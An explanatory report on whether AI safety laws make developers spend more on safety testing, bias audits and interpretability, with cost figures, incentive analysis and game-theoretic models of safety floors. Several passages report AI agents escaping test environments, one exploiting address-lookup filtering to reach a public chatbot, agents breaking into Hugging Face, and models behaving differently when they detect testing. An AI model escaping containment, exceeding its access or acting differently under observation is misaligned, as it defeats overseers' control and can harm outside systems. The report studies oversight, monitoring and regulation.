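# Whether regulation makes AI developers invest more in safety testing, bias testing and interpretability research

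## What the three kinds of safety work are, and why a developer may do too little of them

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, spend some of their money looking for problems in those models. They test for dangerous abilities and check whether a model treats men and women or different races unequally. Some also study the computation inside the model to explain its behavior. Until recently, nearly all of this work was voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The report adds that a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legally required.

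The case for those laws rests partly on the claim that developers left alone will spend too little on this work, and that a rule can make them spend more. The second half of that claim concerns only additional investment, meaning spending that would not have happened without the rule. A law that orders a company to run tests it was already running may have other uses, but it adds no investment.

### What the work consists of and what it costs

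Safety testing means experiments that look for dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model, before or after release. Some of these experiments are large. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better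 at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and a pooled estimate put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Full attendance would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, yet the estimate was imprecise and developers had already begun to replace the models tested.

Most tests are far cheaper, because a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, one run of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $2 on DeepSeek-R1. Tests cost more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. One project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute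 bottleneck* (2026). Hard tests can also require scarce materials. The head of one testing company, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), wanted to build a tougher hacking test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. The staffing estimate in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes five people working full-time for three months on each model, including paperwork.

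These are small sums beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Delay is probably the larger burden. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows its makers' intentions and human values). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That programme goes well beyond testing, so it gives only a sense of scale. In a passage of its announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

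Bias testing checks whether a system's outcomes differ between groups such as sexes or races. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. Suppose an employer uses a model to sort applications from 500 men and 500 women, and the model passes 200 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio well below 1 needs an explanation, but it does not prove unfair treatment, because the two groups' qualifications may differ. A tester can investigate further by giving the model the same application twice with only the name changed.

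A bias test needs only simple arithmetic and little compute. The expense is in staff time and data. Somebody has to find out the applicants' sex and race, which the employer may not have on file, and match them to decisions that the model's developer usually never sees. Testing past decisions delays nothing, although a bad result may hold up the next version.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, not only from its inputs and outputs. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), for instance, researchers used signals from inside a model as the reward during further training, instead of having a second AI model check the answers by searching the web. Collecting the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in computing time, while they estimated the search fees for the alternative at $344,064. The comparison leaves out the research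 needed to find usable signals. For most interpretability work, that research is the main cost, because it takes skilled people years to work on problems they may not solve. Releases rarely wait for this work. The results are also still unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues warn that current techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

### Reasons to do the work without a law

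Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition already leads developers to do a good deal of safety work, because a model that invents facts loses customers. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so all developers presumably work on the problem. The same should hold for most failures that are frequent and that buyers notice. Some safety methods have also improved the product itself. Researchers first devised reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it also made models more helpful.

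Their analysis covers three corporate incentives: usefulness; reputation, which attracts customers and talented staff; and regulation, including rules that governments are still considering. They deliberately left out the values of employees and managers, reasoning that companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

Staff can still put pressure on developers through the labour market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own firm's influence, and he does not measure how much rivals changed.

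Whether customers will pay for safety is less certain. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet, while Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and built one of the world's best-known car brands on safety. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic for its delay. According to Nolan, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the company had been on the stock exchange for less than a month, and it is hard to tell from one morning's price why the shares rose.

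Fear of future law can influence a whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners concluded that a failure at any one plant would bring public anger and tighter regulation on all of them, so they set up a body to police one another. Arbel cites this as a case of an industry developing a safety culture before the rules arrived. But the owners acted after an accident, and Trout, who also considers the body a success, stresses that federal regulators backed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would organise themselves in the same way before an accident.

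### Reasons to do too little

AI causes many harms to people outside a transaction, which economists call externalities. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that people use to make fake intimate images, which harm victims who need not be customers of anyone involved.

A made-up case shows what this does to a budget. Say that a test costs $2 million and, by catching a fault in time, lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand. The test saves society $10 million on average. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage itself, through lost sales and lawsuits, the test saves the developer $1 million, and a company that looks only at profit will not run it. In general the developer gains from a test when

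*p* × *s* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* is the total harm, *s* is the share of the harm that the developer would pay for, and *c* is the cost of the test. Society gains whenever *p* × *H* > *c*. Tests that meet the second condition and fail the first are the ones that go undone.

Competition raises *c*, because the cost of a test includes sales lost to rivals while it runs. Outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market pressure to push firms to release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable.

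Competition does not always work against safety, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can all change the outcome. In a formal model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), competing downstream companies, which adapt a general-purpose AI model for their own use, spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, while the upstream developer may spend too little. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

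The diagnosis has support inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and hoped to counter it by getting companies to compete on safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the race but disputed who should slow it, observing that Amodei's company was winning. Their disagreement depends on whether a leading company can keep setting a good example once that becomes expensive, and there is little evidence on this.

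A developer may also do too little safety research because its rivals can copy the findings without paying for the work. A published safety finding is close to what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the others and nobody can easily keep them from using it. Trout expects this problem to be worst for exploratory research, since the costs come early and the benefits spread widely. Amodei counts the same copying as an advantage, because a published technique makes every company's models safer. Both can be right, since copying spreads existing techniques but weakens the reason to pay for new ones.

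Finally, buyers cannot reward quality if they have no way to judge it. Consumers can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, but Trout argues that a business building a model into its operations has a much harder time assessing it, because the systems are complex, change quickly and come with little information about their training data. Customers then judge the industry as a whole, so a careless developer can benefit from the reputation of careful ones. Outside testers provide only some of the missing information, because they depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former evaluator, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". Even the developer may misread test results, since models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can behave differently.

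### Where the shortfall is likely to be largest

Bias testing protects identifiable people, such as rejected job applicants. They can complain and sometimes hire a lawyer, which gives companies some reason to care about bias. But the developer's customer is the employer, and an applicant cannot detect a pattern from a single rejection, because calculating an impact ratio requires the results for all applicants. The harm is measurable, so the main obstacles are a lack of information and the absence of anyone with a reason to gather it.

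Testing for catastrophic risk protects everyone, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it. Catastrophes are also rare, so a developer that skips the tests will usually see nothing go wrong. Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers as evidence of neglect. In it, 70% said that safety research should have higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI, the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer people chose the strongest answer, "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research. The inference is plausible but rests on a small change of wording, and the survey records researchers' opinions, not companies' budgets. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance against these risks.

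The copying problem suggests a severe shortfall in interpretability research, but the publication record does not quite fit. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Interpretability made up 24% of them and safety evaluations 11%. This may be partly because interpretability papers are relatively harmless to publish, whereas some other safety results would help attackers, so a count of papers is a poor guide to effort. It may also be partly because some interpretability work benefits the developer, for example by providing cheaper training signals. The shortfall is probably in interpretability work that improves no product, such as slow attempts to verify what a model is computing.

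### The legal levers

A government that wants more of this work can make developers bear more of the harm, lower the cost of the work, or require it. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, California makes the commitments in a large developer's published safety framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and assess the risks they pose to society at large, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

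| Lever | What the law does | Cost or benefit that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duties | Makes developers publish safety plans and test results | Lets buyers, staff and critics see quality; makes a broken promise costly |
| Required tests | Makes developers run specified tests | Removes the saving from skipping a test; puts similar costs and delays on rivals |
| Bias audits | Makes companies compare outcomes between groups | Exposes unequal treatment that no single applicant could detect |
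| Inspection and penalties | Sends in officials or outside evaluators and punishes breaches | Raises the chance and the price of getting caught |
| Liability and insurance | Makes developers pay for harm, or insure against it | Raises the developer's share of the harm (*s*) |
| Spending floors | Sets a minimum budget for safety work | Removes the saving from a smaller budget |
| Rewards | Offers tax credits, government contracts or prizes | Lowers the net cost of the work (*c*), including work that rivals can copy |

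## How much developers spend on safety work, and how an effect of law would show

Judging whether any of these measures works requires knowing what developers spend on safety and how that spending changes when a rule is introduced. Little of this information is public. Most of the figures come from the developers themselves, and each counts something different, which makes the figures a poor basis for comparing companies.

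### What developers have disclosed

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development, rather than for customers, in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September so that outsiders could follow how the company divides its resources.

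Anthropic's safety work may have used around $360 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. The $360 million figure assumes that the July week was typical and that research still took about 60% of spending, as it did of compute in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports of the company's finances to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Even so, the estimate is far larger than the few million dollars a year that thorough evaluation is thought to cost, so most of the money presumably goes to other safety work, such as experiments on training methods.

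The share of compute used for safety is an incomplete measure of safety investment. It leaves out salaries, so it understates interpretability research, and it includes very little bias testing. It also depends on the rest of the budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that splits its compute between safety research, customers and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). Extra compute for safety can come from either of the other two. If a developer uses 6 units of research compute on safety and 94 on capabilities, then halves its capability research, the safety share rises from 6% to 11% even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

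Still, outsiders can check compute more easily than most other inputs, which Anthropic gave as one reason for measuring it (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the checking might work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the model and the person who started it. It would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error could be larger than all the safety work Anthropic reported. Such audits might miss a false claim to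 have doubled safety research, even if they caught a false claim to have halved capability research.

In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring many more of its models' actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training.) The figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because a company that monitored only a tenth of its inference could report the same 20% while using 2% of its inference compute on monitoring.

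It is also unrelated to an older and better-known 20%. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share. Even if delivered in full, the pledge would look modest now, because it covered only the compute of 2023 and You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has since roughly tripled each year. On that trend, a fifth of the 2023 amount is less than 1% of the 2026 amount.

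Figures on staff are even scarcer. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again", 2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after several of its models escaped from test environments. The transfer is large, but reliability work includes keeping a service running. The number of people who worked on safety beforehand is also missing, so it is unclear whether the teams grew by a tenth or doubled.

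Counts of tests are easy to inflate. 北京商报 also reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in July and August. That many runs would cost only about $260,000 at the average price in the project that Hugging Face described, a little under $2 per agent run. A high count also doesn't guarantee that the tests were run well. The review found three cases in which models had got out of the test environment and reached real systems because of a mistake in the network settings at an outside testing partner. The two companies affected had noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them.

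Counts of papers, like the one by Delaney and colleagues, measure spending less directly, and so do transparency scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, grades developers on how much they disclose. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the questions and added companies in between. A developer can also raise its score by describing work it was already doing.

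### Paperwork, tests, research and safer models

People who say that a law "works" may mean that it leads to more documents, more tests, more research or safer models. Any of these can occur without the others, and the evidence is much better for documents than for the rest.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. When announcing it, OpenAI said that its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and included internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties. The two laws clearly led OpenAI to write the document, but this doesn't show that they led to any new testing, since by the company's own account most of the practices were already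 in place. The document could still matter later if breaching it brings a fine.

More testing is a better sign of added investment, but a rule can lead a company to repeat an old test in a prescribed format or to move staff from a useful test to a compulsory one. Investment has increased only if total spending on safety work rises.

Research spending is slower to respond to a law and harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was increasing the compute it devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act. Some of that work may be interpretability research. But the first stage of the company's new monitoring also uses detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. Running such a detector is an operating cost, while finding out what the internal activity means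 is research. A law that rewarded "interpretability spending" would give every developer a reason to count both.

Regulation is meant to make models safer, but that is the hardest outcome to observe. Incident counts can mislead, because a company that watches its models more closely will find more misbehaviour. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a closed test environment exploited weak filtering of internet address look-ups to reach a public chatbot outside. New monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. With weaker monitoring, the company might never have recorded the event.

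Developers can also make models safer in ways that don't appear in a safety budget. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company lost sales by delaying the model, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, a gain OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

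Estimates of how much a given amount of research improves safety are largely guesswork. In Gan's simulations, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These results assume that safety research produces knowledge that lowers later risk, at a rate Gan had to choose. They are useful for comparing policies within the model, but they are very weak evidence that research makes real systems safer.

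### What compliance costs, and whether AI will make it cheaper

Compliance has administrative costs, such as writing reports, and substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. The administrative cost of AI law looks small for a large developer. The European staffing estimate comes to only about $625,000 for each model, even assuming a high cost of $500,000 a year per person. The same sum could be serious for a small company with one cheap model.

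*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects estimates of the cost of regulation in other fields. One estimate is that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. California's government estimated the initial cost of its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. In American nuclear plants, quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel.

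The privacy figure is a poor guide to frontier AI law because it adds up costs to businesses across the economy, whereas the AI laws reach only a few developers. The nuclear figures are more useful because they are substantive costs, which grow with the amount of material a plant uses. A rule requiring developers to monitor every AI agent would likewise cost more as use of the models grew. If OpenAI's 20% is typical, such a rule would cost far more than any report.

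O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, mainly argue that AI will do much of the compliance work itself. A capable system could run evaluations, compile the results into a transparency report, watch for incidents and draft the notices that regulators require. They propose that legislatures include an "automatability trigger" in a law, so that its duties take effect only once AI tools can handle most of the work of complying. That would reduce the risk of regulating too early and would help start-ups, which find fixed costs harder to bear.

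The law professor Paul Ohm has predicted that the cost will fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect automation to remove less of it. The kinds of testing described earlier suggest which costs will remain. AI can write up a laboratory trial of what beginners can do with its help, but it cannot replace the beginners. It also cannot recover the sales that a developer loses while a release is delayed. When AI is used to test AI, the system that grades a model may share the model's faults.

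A law with a trigger might also not be in effect when it is most needed, because severe risks may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap.

Falling costs also make investment harder to measure. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests a year at $10,000 each, and automation cuts the price to $1,000 each. If a new law then makes the developer run 400 tests, its spending falls from $1 million to $400,000 while testing quadruples. Someone who looked only at the budget would conclude that the law had reduced safety work. Measuring a law's effect therefore requires data on the work itself as well as on spending.

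### Why cause is hard to establish

The events of 2026 show the difficulty, because safety spending rose while new laws were in place, but probably not mainly because of them. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or reach the internet, and later resumed the work in stages under stricter controls. It also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

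After the escape of 20 September, the company paused work again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape had happened. It introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. These are still at an early stage, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes full safety cases, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as a goal. By mid-November the company had also announced, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would work inside it to examine its models and safeguards.

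OpenAI mentioned no statute when it announced the measures in August. It gave two reasons for them, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that the company also described the measures as part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise links the pause and the shift of resources towards safety to a model's escape. A company's explanation of its own good conduct deserves some suspicion, but the pauses followed the incidents closely, which supports this one.

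Anthropic is a useful comparison because much the same laws apply to it. In August it said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since the two companies acted differently under similar rules, the rules cannot explain the difference. The rules could still have led both companies to do more safety work, but comparing the two would not show it.

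Some confounding factors would remain even in a year when little else changed. The leading developers started safety work early. Most of the safety document that OpenAI is now rewriting dates from 2023, before either California's law or the European one took effect, so lawmakers could borrow from existing practices. Compliance with a law based on those practices will be almost perfect on its first day, with almost no additional investment.

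Developers also anticipate laws and help shape them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported the state laws on publishing safety practices, and that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. A company that expects a stricter rule may start spending a year or two ahead of it. That spending is an effect of law, but it appears in the records as voluntary. Political pressure short of legislation can have the same effect. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, although the decision may have been unrelated to the meeting.

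These problems are worse when a law covers few developers. For example, a law might cover five developers, each with a safety share of 6%. If one of them doubles its share to 12% after an accident and the other four change nothing, the average rises by 1.2 percentage points even though the law has had no effect.

The laws may still have an effect that wasn't visible in 2026, because some rules are meant to prevent a decline. If a developer would have cut its testing under strong competition and a binding commitment prevents it, spending stays level. That effect would show mainly in years when competition is strong and there has been no recent accident. In 2026 the companies had new reasons of their own to be careful, so it was close to the worst year to look for this effect.

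### What a convincing test would look like

One good design compares developers that a law covers with similar developers that it does not, before and after the law takes effect:

effect = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁)

Here *C* is the average safety effort of the covered developers, *U* is the average for the others, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the law. If the covered developers increase safety work from 6% to 9% of their research compute and the others from 3% to 5%, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as those caused by general alarm after an accident.

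The laws' compute thresholds could define the two groups, because a developer that trains a model with just under 10^26 operations probably resembles one that uses just over that number. But the method works only if both groups' safety spending would have changed in the same way without the law, and the incidents of 2026 affected the largest developers most. A company near the threshold may also keep its training just below it to escape the law, which makes the groups less alike. Or it may adopt the rules early because its next model will cross the threshold, which hides part of the law's effect.

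Comparing a company's spending before and after a rule removes the need to find a similar company that the rule doesn't cover, but it requires figures from before the rule, and preferably from before anyone expected it. Anthropic's estimate covers one week in July 2026, which is too late to be a baseline for laws already passed. It could be a baseline for later laws if the company repeats the estimate with the same definitions. The compute-allocation reports in California's SB 27 could make such repeated estimates routine.

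Specific requirements in a law can also help show its effect. If a statute requires tests for biological risks but not for hacking, and only biological testing jumps in the month the duty begins, coincidence or a general change in attitudes is an unlikely explanation. Internal records would be even better evidence, such as a budget request that cites a legal duty and a reply that grants the money for that reason. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's incidents may reveal some of these records.

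Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that it was too early to assess the new laws in detail. More information about what developers do has come out since then, especially about compute and monitoring. But there have also been accidents and pauses, and any estimate of the law's effect now has to separate it from theirs.

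## What economic models predict when the law sets a safety floor

Nobody yet has the data to measure how AI safety laws affect spending, so the most specific predictions come from economic models. These assume that each company does whatever earns it the most, given what the others will do. The modeller adds a safety floor, which is a legal minimum level of safety, and works out how the companies respond. In one prominent model a floor can lower safety, although one would expect it to raise safety or, if companies already exceed it, to change nothing. This cannot happen in a more recent model, mainly because the developer earns its money in a different way.

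### How a floor can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for one market. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The developer brings its model to some level of safety and pays for the work.
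3. The downstream company adds more safety, or none, and pays for what it adds.
4. The product earns revenue, which the companies share in proportions they settled before either of them invested.

Either company can walk away if it expects a loss, and then both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only feature of the product that matters. If *β*₀ is the safety of the developer's model and *β*₁ the safety of the finished product, the payoffs are

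developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

downstream company: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two companies' costs. Costs grow with the square of the improvement, so each further unit of improvement costs more than the last.

A simple example, with numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, shows how a floor can backfire. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, revenue equals the product's final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

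Without a law, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further work would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.50/2 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires finished products to reach 0.40 but sets no requirement for the developer. The companies already exceed this floor. If the developer stops its safety work, the downstream company will now add the whole 0.40, since it still earns 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is better than leaving the market. The developer then earns 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Without the law, stopping would have reduced the developer's earnings to 0.125, because the downstream company would still have added only 0.25.

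The paper's general formulas give the same numbers. Without a law, the developer adds *δr*/2*c*₀ and the downstream company adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*₁, and both equal 0.25 here. With a floor *θ* on the finished product, the least the developer can add without losing the downstream company as a partner is *θ* − √((1 − *δ*)*rθ*/*c*₁), or zero if that is negative. For a floor of 0.40, this is 0.40 − 0.447, which is negative, so the developer's minimum is zero.

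| Floors in the example | Developer adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Total spending on safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer 0.25, product 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
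| Developer 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the floor of 0.40 applies only to the product, the developer stops spending on safety and another company does all the work. Each further improvement costs that company more, so total spending on safety rises by 28% even though the product becomes less safe. A regulator who looked only at the industry's spending would conclude that the law had succeeded. Also requiring 0.25 from the developer restores safety to 0.50.

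Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety in this example. Floors below that range change nothing, and floors above it raise safety, although the developer then takes all the profit. The harmful range depends on how the companies divide revenue. It runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer's share is 20%, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if the share is 80%.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety floor on the downstream company backfires at some levels whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A revised version of the paper lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. A floor still backfires at some levels whenever the companies would have invested in both without a law. If they would have invested only in performance, a floor cannot backfire, because the developer has no voluntary safety work to withdraw. The danger is therefore greatest for faults that buyers notice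 and pay to avoid, and smaller for catastrophic risks, which the market gives developers little reason to test for.

The worked example also exaggerates the danger, because it doesn't let the companies change their revenue split after the law passes. The floor of 0.40 cuts their joint payoff from 0.375 to 0.24, so they have a strong reason to renegotiate. If they lowered the developer's share to 39%, the developer would do better by resuming its safety work. Safety would return to 0.50 and the joint payoff to about 0.37, although the developer would want a side payment for agreeing. Renegotiation does not remove the problem entirely. In the paper's own example, where the companies choose the split with the highest joint payoff after learning of the floor, a floor of 0.49 still lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, though this is a much smaller loss than in the worked example.

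### Why companies may want a floor

The second main result, which is more encouraging, is that safety floors on both companies can raise safety and increase what both companies earn. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The companies could not reach this outcome by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had added 0.50, the downstream company would earn more by adding only 0.25 (earning 0.3125) than by adding the 0.50 it had promised (earning 0.25). The developer would expect this and never make the extra investment. A law that binds both companies solves this problem, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

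This works only with moderate floors. If the floors in the example rise to 0.75 for the developer and 1.50 for the product, each company is back to earning 0.1875. If they rise above 1.00 and 2.00, both companies would lose money and leave the market.

### A model in which floors do not backfire

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. Tsoy's model has one developer and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and chooses how much to produce. The firms bear the cost of accidents. Safety training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

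Because of the diminishing returns, each firm adds safety only until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 100 units. If the developer supplies 40, the firm adds 60, and if the developer supplies 30, the firm adds 70. A floor below the target changes nothing because firms would reach the target without any law. A floor above the target makes the final product safer, and the developer never invests less than it would without the floor.

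A firm with high safety costs gains less from using the AI model, so it will pay a lower fee. The developer would therefore bear part of the cost of any safety work it left to the firms, and it has no reason to leave them more. In the economic model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, the developer's share of revenue doesn't depend on what the downstream company spends, so the developer can shift costs to its partner for free.

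Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other paper's simple cost functions and to its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The worked example can separate these causes if it keeps the same costs and single downstream company but has the two companies negotiate a fixed fee after the developer has finished its safety work. In this version, the fee is half of what the downstream company gains from using the model. Without a law, the developer adds 0.25 to safety. The downstream company adds 0.50 because it now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so total safety is 0.75. The fee is 0.25, and the developer earns 0.1875 after its costs.

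With a floor of 0.65, if the developer did no safety work, the downstream company would have to spend about 0.42 to earn 0.65, and the fee would fall to 0.11. The developer would earn less than before, so it keeps doing safety work and the floor does not backfire. The new fee is enough to prevent the backfire, even with the old cost functions and no competition between downstream firms.

Real contracts fall between the two economic models. Developers train an AI model before they sell access to it, which fits Tsoy's order of events, and a large customer can bargain over the price. But many small companies pay a published price, and their safety costs affect the developer only if they buy less. A safety floor would therefore most plausibly backfire where a developer has many small customers with few alternatives.

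Even if regulation doesn't backfire, the developer in Tsoy's model may invest too little in safety. It pays for safety work before it negotiates fees with the firms, and those fees recover only part of the benefit. The firms would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

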